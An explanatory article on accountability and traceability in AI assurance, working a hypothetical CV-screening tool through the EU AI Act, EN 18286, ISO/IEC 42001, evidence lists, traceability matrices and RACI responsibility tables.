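# Accountability and Traceability in AI Assurance: What Frameworks Require and How Engineers Meet It

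## What accountability and traceability mean in AI assurance

AI assurance means examining an AI system, and the process that produced it, to give other people grounds for trusting claims about the system. These claims may concern accuracy, safety, fairness or compliance with a law. The people who rely on them are usually not the system's builders but customers, regulators, judges, or members of the public whom the system has affected. *Mind the Gap*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), treats assurance as a family of methods that includes assessment, audit and certification. CISAC notes that the field's standards and its criteria for accrediting outside auditors are still evolving.

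The ideas of accountability and traceability recur throughout the frameworks. Accountability here means that an identifiable person or body must explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Traceability means that somebody can use records to reconstruct how people specified, built, tested, changed and operated a system. Other documents use both words differently. In *The AI Assurance Landscape*, Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 50 frameworks and reports for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and often found conflicting definitions or no definition at all.

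In a hypothetical case, a firm of 60 people sells a CV-screening tool built on a language model that another company hosts. Its customer is an employer that receives 40,000 applications a month. In March the tool scores one applicant too low for an interview, and in September she complains. Can an outsider trace her score back to the version of the tool that produced it, the data behind that version, the test it passed and the person who approved it?

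The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. High-risk uses carry the fullest duties, which the Act divides mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Here the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The company hosting the language model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model and not of the screening tool.

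### Accountability as a relation

AI researchers took their usual definition of accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens asked how anyone could establish whether European institutions were accountable. He found that the word had become too vague to use for this, like "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he defined accountability in a way that could be checked, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

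Account-giving of this sort usually has three stages: informing, questioning and judging. Suppose the employer reviews the screening tool once a year. The firm hands over its test results. The employer then asks why the firm tested only on CVs written in English, and the firm has to answer. The employer judges the answer and renews or cancels the contract. A press release about the same test results would not get past the first stage, because it addresses nobody in particular and nobody has a right to a reply.

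Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens argues that being held to account differs from volunteering information because a penalty is possible, even if none is imposed. He still avoids the word "sanction" because an ombudsman can be very effective and often has no power to punish. The forum that judges also does not have to be the one that acts. For example, national audit offices expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An outside examiner of an AI system can work the same way, as long as a regulator or a customer is prepared to act on the findings.

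*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, reduces the accountability relation to five elements: an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications. If one is missing, there is no accountability. Bovens does not list standards separately, but adding them matters in practice because engineers need to know what a forum will judge them against to know which records to keep.

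In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), accountability also differs from responsibility, which means obligations defined in advance. The firm assigns responsibility when it names a "model owner". Accountability applies when a court, a supervisor or an auditor asks that person, or the firm, to explain what happened.

Some researchers treat the AI system itself as the actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition directly to AI and complains that too often people cannot question today's systems, let alone sanction them. Ward and colleagues also define "accountable" as a property of a system. Under the AI Act, however, the two main roles, provider and deployer, can be held only by a person, a public authority or some other body. That seems the better choice for assurance, because a fine or a lost contract falls on the firm, even though a model that explains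 its own scores fluently may help a forum understand them.

### Why a record is necessary but not enough

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens repeats a history that begins in 1085, when William I required England's property holders to declare what they possessed and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Citizens now question the authorities instead, but accountability still depends on a written account.

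Without a record, the forum can only ask people what they remember when it reaches the questioning stage. The applicant complains six months after the event, and by then the engineer who approved the release may have left and the model's host may have withdrawn the version in question. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) points out that financial auditors consider this kind of questioning weak evidence and combine it with inspecting documents or repeating the work. Their standards also treat undocumented work as not done, the paper notes.

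A record alone is not enough for accountability, though. The firm would be transparent if it published every test result and release note, but Bovens regards transparency as only a prerequisite of accountability, because publication need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats records as support for identifiable actors, ways of questioning them and possible consequences, not as a substitute for any of these.

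### Two meanings of traceability

Software engineers had a concept of traceability long before the AI Act. The reference definition is in ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), the international standard for software life cycles (ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207). As Azarang quotes it, traceability is the "degree to which a relationship can be established" among entities such as requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks, especially where one precedes another. The *traceability* entry in the online glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has a shorter definition, "discernible association". Engineers usually use a table that pairs each requirement with the tests that check it. If the screening firm requires that a gap in employment must not lower a score, the table should let an engineer trace that requirement to its test and back.

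*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging from the European standards body CEN (prEN 18229-1), adds a second meaning of traceability. It defines the term broadly as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history", from specification to retirement. A note gives a narrower sense for Article 12 of the AI Act, which covers automatic logging. In that sense, the logs must allow somebody to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. CEN put the draft out for comment in May 2026, so the wording may change.

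A system can pass one of those checks and fail the other. Intended purpose means the use the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the employer started using the correct version of the CV tool to choose staff for redundancy, it would pass the version check but fail the purpose check.

Traceability in the engineering sense links items such as requirements and tests, many of which exist before anyone uses the product. In the logging sense, it means recording what a running system did. The firm can have either without the other. It may have a complete table of requirements and tests but omit the model version from its logs, so nobody can tell whether the tested tool scored the applicant. Or the logs may identify the version, but nobody can find the tests that covered it.

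Both senses of traceability require a baseline, the engineering term for a version that was formally approved and frozen at a stated time. Engineers test a baseline, and investigators compare the logs with it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* combines the two senses, defining traceability as reconstructing the artefacts, configurations and decisions behind a system's behaviour at a given time and linking the outcome back to design choices, data and responsible parties. Addressing the applicant's complaint requires traceability in this fuller sense.

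### Logs and hashes

A log is an automatically made, time-stamped record of events in a system. CEN's draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur. A reviewer's failure to open an application they should have opened would therefore count as an event. Logs follow criteria set in advance, so they will lack any detail those criteria left out.

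A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one. Anyone with a file and its earlier hash can therefore check whether the file has changed. They can't check this from the name, because somebody can rewrite "screening instructions, version 7" without renaming it. Azarang describes a software operation in which every hash in the release record was correct, but the release's name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row.

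Hashes also have limits. A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not who made them or whether they are any good. The screening firm can hash its own code and instructions, but it cannot hash a model on another company's servers, so it depends on the version name that the host supplies. This gap is general. Azarang reviewed the documentation of 47 delivery platforms and found none that by default records a hash covering everything that determines an AI system's behaviour.

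### Provenance, traceability and justification

Azarang separates three levels that people often confuse. Provenance is where a thing came from. Traceability is how things relate to each other. Justification (his term is "justifiability") is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the decision to release. Only a check of justification can find that the decision was unwarranted.

Suppose the firm tests its tool on Monday, an engineer edits the instructions to the language model on Tuesday, and a manager approves the release on Wednesday, citing Monday's test. The firm knows who wrote the instructions and where the test CVs came from, so the provenance is in order. The records also link the test to the release and the release to the manager. But the approval had no basis, because nobody tested the edited version.

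Azarang reports a similar case, in which a delivery pipeline authorised a release on evidence that did not identify what it described. The pipeline had a test stage that could block a release, but the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records. The only surviving identifier named a slot in the running system and was the same for two different releases. None of the pipeline's own checks flagged the problem. An outside tool found it by reading the published records.

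His test of justification is deliberately mechanical. It blocks a release when a required link is missing, but it does not check whether the manager thought about the evidence or just clicked "approve". It also applies to releases, whereas the applicant is complaining about a decision about her. Ward and colleagues call a particular outcome "justifiable" when there is an adequate reason for it that can withstand scrutiny. A well-tested release can still give one person an indefensible score, so showing that the release was warranted answers only part of her complaint.

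### Assurance, audit and the independence of the examiner

An audit examines a system or its records against set criteria and produces findings. *Systems and software engineering* adds that the examination is independent, and gives contracts, specifications and standards as possible criteria. Audit is one part of assurance.

Sources differ on how much broader assurance is than auditing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026), which proposes its own assurance framework, takes the distinction from business accounting, where an audit verifies a company's statements and assurance also examines the processes that produce them. In the paper's account, an AI audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find fault, while assurance examines both outcomes and processes throughout a system's life in order to improve it.

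The contrasts are useful but oversimplified. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers describe "process audits" and audits that continue throughout a system's life. An auditor can, for example, examine how the screening firm approves its releases. An audit's defining features are that it has criteria and ends in findings, and it can supply evidence to a wider assurance effort whatever its timing or tone.

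Examinations also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party examination, an organisation checks itself, as when the screening firm reviews its own release records. In a second-party examination, someone with a stake in the result does the checking, typically a customer such as the employer. A third party is independent of both, but definitions of that independence vary. Kim and colleagues count anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include another department of the same firm. ISO's vocabulary for systems and software engineering (2017) requires recognised independence from "the parties involved", a requirement that such a department would struggle to meet.

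Third-party auditors are more independent than insiders but may not get to see critical records. Insiders can reach the data and the people but have a conflict of interest. Kim and colleagues add that audits of AI systems rarely lead to anyone being held accountable. One reason, which they take from earlier research by Birhane and others, is that auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and overlook the organisation around it.

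The applicant is further removed from the system than any of these examiners. In CEN's note on logs, a competent authority or the provider verifies how the system ran. She is neither, so someone would probably have to follow the trail on her behalf. It would start with the employer, which holds her application, and continue at the firm, which holds the tests and the approval. For any change to the underlying model, it would end at the company that hosts the model. Singh, Cobbe and Norval call tracing such a chain "decision provenance". According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommender system, they argue that accountability requires exposing data flows across organisational boundaries as well as inspecting the model. The same study finds that earlier research identifies what should be traceable, but does not map where the trail breaks in a large platform's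 working recommender.

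## Turning framework requirements into a list of evidence

A firm can explain the applicant's score only from records it decided to keep before she applied. Laws and standards usually prompt that decision, but few of their clauses specify which records to keep. For example, the AI Act requires "an accountability framework", but the provider must work out which document would prove that it has one. Engineers therefore need an evidence list, a table that links each requirement to the record showing that the firm meets it and gives the record's owner, location and retention period.

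The list of evidence depends on how the product works. In the screening example, the employer uploads a job description and the CVs. The firm's software extracts the text of each CV, sends it to the hosted language model with a set of instructions, and receives a score from 0 to 100 with a short explanation. Recruiters see the applicants in order of score and rarely open applications that score below 60. The firm wrote the instructions, the surrounding code and the tests, but did not train the model.

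### What the frameworks demand, and with what force

Of the main frameworks, only the AI Act is law. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the AI system goes on the market and to keep it current. Article 12 requires that the AI system be able to record events automatically. Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is the set of written policies, procedures and instructions a firm uses to make sure its products comply. It must cover thirteen listed items, from design control to staff responsibilities. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical and quality-system documents for ten years, and Article 19 requires it to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

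Under Article 26, the employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. A breach by the provider or the employer can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small firms.

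ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside body can certify a firm against it. Its Annex A lists 38 controls, including ones on AI roles, technical documentation, event logs (kept at least while the system is in use) and a process for recording where data came from. A firm may leave out a control if it justifies the exclusion in a document called the statement of applicability. Two certified firms can therefore hold quite different records, so a customer who is shown a certificate should also ask for the statement.

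NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is also voluntary and offers no certificate. It groups its recommended outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Several outcomes concern records, such as clear documentation of roles, an inventory of AI systems, and details of test sets and metrics. But the framework sets no retention periods or pass marks, so it works better as a checklist for the firm than as criteria for an auditor.

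The British government has relied on guidance. *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes techniques such as impact assessment and bias audit. The department's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) suggests which techniques to use before buying a hiring tool and which to use once it is running. Neither document is binding, so a British employer's legal risk comes from equality and data protection law, where the same test results could help its defence.

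| Framework | Force | Roles | Documents | Logs and data origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with fines | Separate duties for provider and deployer; written staff responsibilities | Technical and quality-system documents, for ten years | Automatic logs, for at least six months; origin of data |
| EN 18286:2026 | Voluntary; harmonised standard aimed at Article 17 | Roles and authorities inside the provider | Compliance strategy, product documentation, control of changes | Data management; a separate standard will cover logging |
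| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; certifiable | Control on AI roles | Control on technical documentation | Controls on event logs and data provenance; exclusions need a reason |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary; no certificate | Clear, documented roles | System inventory, test sets, metrics | Monitoring in use; no retention period |
| UK assurance guidance | Advisory | Governance recommendations | Impact assessments, bias audits, test results | No general logging rule |

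A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has already done part of the work for the Act. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a webinar by the certification company BSI, compared Article 17 with the existing standards. They found a large overlap in management responsibility, planning and document control, but nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or planning for compliance with the Act. Its verification requirements apply to the firm's process rather than to each AI system. A certificate could help the screening firm show that it has a procedure for testing releases, but not that the release that scored the applicant passed. BSI sells certification and gains if customers think they need a second standard, but its comparison fits the text of Article 17.

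### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for recruitment tools, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

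One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC for standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025.

A system that a provider sold before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the same applies to later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

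If the screening firm first sells its tool in January 2027, it could still be selling it in 2029 without the Act's technical documentation, as long as the design has not changed significantly. Keeping the design stable is hard when the product is built on another company's model. When the host retires a model version, the firm has to move to another and decide whether the change is significant. So the firm needs evidence even to claim the exemption: the date of the first sale, a baseline of the design on that date, and a reasoned note on each later change. Unless the firm can prove the exemption, the high-risk duties applied to the tool if it scored the applicant in March 2028, though not if it scored her in March 2027.

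### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October. Once a European standard is cited there, an authority must presume that those who follow it meet the legal duties it covers.

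The standard is aimed at Article 17, so it covers how the provider runs its work and leaves out most of what the Act requires of the AI system itself. Naderi and colleagues list separate drafts on risk management, data governance, logging and human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. According to European Parliament Research, all were still in development in October 2026. Even if the screening firm followed EN 18286 fully, it would gain no presumption that its tool logs enough or scores people accurately.

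Even for Article 17, the presumption of conformity may not apply. Under Article 40 of the Act, systems that follow harmonised standards are presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, and the European Commission's request to the standards bodies refers to Articles 9 to 15, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment left that sentence of Article 40 unchanged, although a new passage on standards for regulated products refers to a presumption covering both sections. Read literally, Article 40 gives no legal presumption that a provider complying with EN 18286 has a proper quality system, though compliance is good evidence of one. The Commission presumably intended its citation of the standard to have some effect, and no court has had reason to settle the point while the duties are not in force. Harmonised standards include an annex that maps their clauses to the law,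 which in EN 18286 is Annex ZA. A provider should copy that map into its evidence list instead of assuming that the citation covers everything.

Where no harmonised standard exists, the provider has to show compliance another way. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives four options for each essential requirement: a cited harmonised standard, a common specification adopted by the Commission, some other standard, or another technical solution. Providers may combine them. The draft's example of the last option is a maker of AI fall detectors that uses its own method, based on an in-depth risk assessment. For now, the screening firm has no harmonised standard for logging or accuracy. It can draw on CEN's unfinished logging standard, but it should record why it thinks the result is good enough.

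### From a clause to a record

An evidence list should start from the framework's clauses, because a firm that starts from its existing documents will find a clause for each document and may never notice the clauses that have no evidence. Many clauses contain several duties, and each duty needs its own row.

The next step is to rewrite the duty as a testable claim about this particular tool. Article 12 of the AI Act requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events over its lifetime. For this tool, the claim could be "Every score produces a log entry with the application number, time, model version and instruction version." An engineer can test that by scoring ten CVs and counting the entries, whereas "Our logging complies with the AI Act" is too vague to test.

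The firm then chooses the record that would convince a sceptic, and names an owner who can produce and correct it. The location listed should lead to the exact version of the record, not just to a shared drive. Here are five rows for the screening tool.

| Clause | Claim | Record | Owner | Location | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 10(2)(b): origin of data | Every CV in the test set has a known source and original purpose | Dataset register with source, date and hash | Test lead | Data register | Ten years for the register; less for the CVs |
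| Art. 12(1): automatic logs | Every score produces an entry with the four agreed fields | Logging test for this release, with the entries | Platform engineer | Release folder | Ten years |
| Art. 15(3): declared accuracy | The instructions for use give the accuracy measured on the version sold | Evaluation report naming the version; matching page of the instructions | Test lead | Release folder | Ten years |
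| Art. 17(1)(m): staff responsibilities | The person who approved this release had the authority to refuse it | Role register in force that day; signed approval | Managing director | Quality-system folder | Ten years |
| Art. 25(4): suppliers | The model's host must give notice before it changes or withdraws a version | Signed agreement; notices received | Company lawyer | Contract store | Length of the contract plus ten years |

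Two of these rows depend on an interpretation of the law and should be marked that way. The Act applies its data-quality rules only to the test data when development involves no model training. The screening firm didn't train a model, so it can argue that the rules cover only its test CVs. A regulator might disagree, because someone else did train the model inside the tool.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with suppliers on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. It does not mention notice of version changes, but the firm has reasonably inferred that it needs such notice, since it cannot test a version it does not know about. The European Union added breaches of this paragraph to the list of finable offences in 2026, so a missing agreement can now itself lead to a fine.

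The list should state the legal minimum retention period for each record, the period the firm has chosen, and the reason for that choice. The applicant complains six months after her score, just as the minimum period for logs runs out. A firm that deletes logs on the first permitted day might lose hers that week. But it can't keep everything, because data protection law limits how long it may hold personal data. Someone other than the owner should also try to open each record from its stated location before the firm relies on it.

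### Following one requirement to its test result

An evidence list does not show how a legal duty became a piece of software. For that, engineers extend their table of requirements and tests into a requirements traceability matrix, which adds the source of each requirement, the part of the design that implements it and the test result. The firm's rule that a gap in employment must not lower a score might produce this chain:

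| Link | Identifier | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Art. 9(2)(a) | Identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights |
| Risk | R-14 | Penalising gaps disadvantages people who took parental or sick leave |
| Requirement | REQ-31 | A 14-month gap lowers the score by more than one point in at most 1% of CVs |
| Design | DES-22 | Software replaces employment dates with total months of experience before the model receives the CV |
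| Test | T-57 | 400 pairs of CVs with equal experience and skills; one CV in each pair has the gap |
| Result | T-57, second run | Two pairs over the limit (0.5%): pass |

In the first run, 12 of the 400 pairs (3%) went over the limit, so the tool failed. The engineers found that the model was reading the gap from the employment dates, so they added a step that removes those dates. The failed run also belongs in the matrix, because it is the reason DES-22 exists. An engineer who later deletes that step to simplify the code can look up what it was for.

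Reading the matrix forwards from the law shows whether any requirement lacks a test. Reading it backwards from the software can reveal a feature with no matching requirement, such as a bonus for certain universities that an engineer added at a customer's request.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Language models can give the same CV different scores on different runs, so the team should first score each unchanged CV twice. If those scores differ by three points, a test with a one-point limit mostly measures noise. Two failures in 400 pairs are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. To claim with the same confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the team would need no more than two failures in about 630 pairs. REQ-31 should therefore specify whether the 1% refers to the test sample or to all CVs of this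 kind.

If a quarter of the employer's 40,000 monthly applicants have such a gap, a 1% failure rate would affect 100 people a month. The test lead should therefore not choose the 1% figure alone, and the matrix should record who chose it.

In CEN's draft, verification confirms through objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements, while validation also covers whether those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. T-57 verifies REQ-31, but it cannot show that 14 months was the right gap to test. Even with every link in the matrix in place, someone who spent six years caring for a parent might still get a lower score.

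### How the list goes wrong

A policy does not prove that a control is working. The firm's logging policy shows what the firm meant to do, and it would read the same if logging had stopped. The draft of EN 18286 distinguishes documents that an organisation creates in order to operate from evidence of compliance and results achieved. The logging policy is an operating document, while the log entries from ten test CVs are evidence of compliance and results. Policies still belong on the list because Article 17 requires written ones, but they prove only that the policies exist.

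Another mistake is to cite one record for several clauses without saying which part supports each. If the firm cites its 40-page "annual AI review" in twelve rows, an auditor has to guess which page supports which clause, and the review may not cover some clauses. Reusing a record is fine if each row gives the page and the fact. For example, the evaluation report can support the accuracy claim and also show which test data the firm used. But a record about one product cannot be evidence for another. Naderi and colleagues describe documentation under EN 18286 as common to the whole quality system, with the evidence tied to each AI system.

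Some clauses set no numerical threshold. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The firm has to choose a threshold before it tests, because one chosen afterwards tends to sit just below the result. For oversight, the firm and the employer could add 50 deliberately mis-scored CVs to the recruiters' queue each quarter and require them to catch at least 40. The results would be far better evidence of effective oversight than a screenshot of the override button. Where no sensible number exists, the row can hold a reasoned judgement with the reviewer's name, as long as nobody presents it as a test result.

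The evidence list can also misstate the law. Naderi and colleagues' slides include the incorrect claim that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Providers of recruitment tools carry out the assessment themselves, and deployers do not have to undergo one. Among the Annex III uses, the 2026 amendment's list of codes for outside assessors covers only biometric systems. A firm that copied its clauses from the slides would pay for an assessment that the law does not require, so the wording in the evidence list should come from the Act.

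### Cost and proportion

The Commission's estimates of what this work costs vary a lot with what they include. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is at most about 8.5% of the system's value. The Commission also expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

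The quality management system costs much more. In a study for the Commission's impact assessment, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a firm without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Both sets of figures predate the final text of the Act and the relief for small firms, so they are a rough guide at best.

Whether these sums are excessive depends on how many people the tool affects. The higher set-up figure, spread over five years, comes to €66,000 a year, or €137,400 with maintenance. The screening tool handles 480,000 applications a year for its one customer, so the quality system would cost about 29 cents per application. A similar firm whose customers together receive only 400 applications a month would pay almost €29 per application.

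The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's duties are excessive, and the arithmetic supports her argument for that smaller seller. The European Union conceded in the 2026 amendment that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", but it blamed late standards and slow preparation by national authorities and kept most of the duties.

It did make some of them easier to meet. With 60 staff, the screening firm counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) unless its finances exceed the EU's limits. It may supply its technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce and outside assessors must accept. Small mid-caps, broadly companies that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff, may use the form too. The lower ceiling on fines now also applies to them.

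Only SMEs may simplify parts of the quality system, and only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. A corporate shareholder with a quarter of the shares can disqualify a firm, although EU rules exempt some investors. The Commission must publish guidelines on which parts a firm may simplify. For everyone else, Article 17 scales the system to the size of the organisation without lowering the required rigour or level of protection. A small firm may write a shorter testing procedure, but it still needs the 400 pairs of CVs.

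That seems right for the tests, since a firm of 60 people can turn away as many applicants as a firm of 6,000. Another argument for the duties is that missing records harm people other than the company that failed to keep them. Without records, neither the applicant nor the employer can show whether the tool treated her fairly. Staff numbers and turnover are a poor measure of that harm, and the number of people a tool scores would be a better one. The smaller seller does get the relief, though, and the simplified quality system will probably help it more than the documentation form, because most of the spending is on the quality system.

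A firm that cannot produce all the evidence at once should start with the records it could not recreate later: logs, test results for each version, signed approvals and the host's notices of model changes. It can write missing policies afterwards.

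## Deciding who answers for what

Each record on the evidence list has an owner, but somebody must also answer for the decisions behind the records. The applicant missed an interview because the firm released a certain version of the tool, recruiters rarely opened applications that scored below 60, and nobody stopped the tool. It is quite possible that nobody chose 60 as the cutoff. Recruiters may have run out of time at about that point in the list until the habit became a rule, in which case the firm could not use its logs to explain the cutoff to her.

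### One owner for each decision

Project managers often decide who answers for what with a responsibility assignment matrix, usually called a RACI matrix, which has one row for each decision. Each row records who does the work (responsible), who answers for the result (accountable), who gives an opinion beforehand (consulted) and who hears about it afterwards (informed). Several people can share the work, but only one can answer for the result, because two people could each assume that the other had checked it.

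Nobody would read a matrix that covered every decision. A decision needs a row if a mistake could change who gets an interview and no later step would reliably catch it. For the screening tool, four decisions clearly qualify: accepting data, setting the score threshold, approving a release and suspending the tool. Suspension needs two rows because the employer can stop using the tool and the firm can switch off a version for every customer.

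| Decision | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a set of CVs as test data | Data engineer | Test lead | Company lawyer | Head of product |
| Setting the score threshold | Employer's recruitment analyst | Employer's head of recruitment | Firm's test lead; employer's equality officer | Recruiters; firm's head of product |
| Approving a release | Platform engineer | Head of product | Test lead; company lawyer | Managing director; employer |
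| Suspending the tool at the employer | Employer's IT administrator | Employer's head of recruitment | Nobody before the stop | Recruiters; the firm; the authority |
| Withdrawing a version from all customers | Platform engineer | Managing director | Test lead | All customers; the authority |

The employer should set the threshold because it determines how many applications its recruiters will read. But the head of recruitment needs the firm's figures to choose it sensibly. Suppose lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 would reduce the share of suitable applicants who score below it from 4% to 1.5%, but would give recruiters 5,000 more applications to read each month. The test lead can supply those numbers, and the head of recruitment has to decide whether the extra reading is worth it. If the firm ships the tool with a default threshold of 60, most customers will probably keep it, and the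 firm will have made the decision for them. The tool should therefore have no default threshold and should prompt the employer to enter one.

A failed test should automatically block a release. If a version passes, the head of product decides whether it is good enough to sell. If the head of product releases it against the test lead's advice, the record should contain that advice and the reason for overriding it. The firm should also check that its release software records approvals.

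The managing director decides on withdrawal because the head of product approved the version and would otherwise be judging their own decision. The two owners of a suspension decision each need a deputy, because the tool scores about 1,300 applications a day and waiting a week for someone to return from holiday would mean more than 9,000 further scores.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* legally requires deployers, including employers, to suspend use of an AI system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

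### What the Act and the code of practice require

Article 17(1)(m) of the AI Act requires providers to write an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of "the management and other staff" (July 2026 wording, from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*), so listing only engineers would not be enough. The framework must cover the other twelve aspects of the quality management system, including testing, data management, incident reporting and resources.

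Despite its name, the accountability framework mostly concerns responsibility, meaning obligations defined in advance. The clause does not require each duty to have a single owner or the owner to be able to refuse anything, and it does not create a forum for questioning the owner. Other parts of the Act provide such a forum by letting authorities demand documents and fine the firm.

The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a template, suggesting who could take responsibility for each of the twelve aspects, such as a lawyer for the compliance strategy and a quality manager for serious incidents. It recommends separate development and testing teams for providers of any size, but allows one AI system manager to run both data and risk management in a small firm.

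Even this template leaves some ownership unclear. Its summary table assigns risk management to a chief data officer or the AI system's owner, while the accompanying text suggests a chief risk officer. The template also assigns procedures rather than decisions. A firm could fill it in and still not know who may release a version that barely passed its tests, so the screening firm also needs a table that assigns decisions.

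The company that hosts the language model may have to follow a more detailed scheme. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk (broadly the most capable ones), not to AI systems such as the screening tool. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the code on who manages these risks. Measure 8.1 requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in its safety framework. The screening firm could divide responsibilities the same way on a smaller scale.

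| Responsibility | What the holder does | Rough equivalent at the screening firm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk, normally from the board | A board member |
| Risk ownership | Manages the risk and the response to serious incidents | Head of product |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helps the owners and checks their work, without running the business that creates the risk | Test lead |
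| Risk assurance | Tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate | An outside reviewer |

When responsibility for a risk is split four ways, only the risk owner makes the decisions. The other three parties supervise, challenge or examine those decisions, so the split avoids the shared ownership that a RACI matrix is supposed to prevent. The Commission's study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist.

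*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks developers' frameworks for similar roles, including an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee. These frameworks are policies, so they are weak evidence that the roles work in practice.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

The screening firm's matrix cannot bind the model's host or the employer, so the law and contracts have to divide responsibility between the companies. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The screening firm is an integrator, and the Act treats it as the tool's provider.

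Fine-tuning the model on old CVs would probably not make the firm the model's provider as well. The Act does not settle the point, but *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, describes using a third of the original computing effort as enough to create a "new" model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand CVs would use a tiny fraction of that.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an employer becomes a provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one. It also becomes a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could become a provider without writing any code.

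The Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned for in its original conformity assessment. The screening firm can use this to protect its customers. If the firm tests and documents thresholds from 50 to 70, an employer that moves from 60 to 65 remains a deployer, but one that rewrites the model's instructions probably does not.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the employer uses the unaltered CV tool to choose staff for redundancy. The employer breaks its duty to follow the instructions for use, but the rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and the employer has not modified the software. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. These guidelines may settle such cases.

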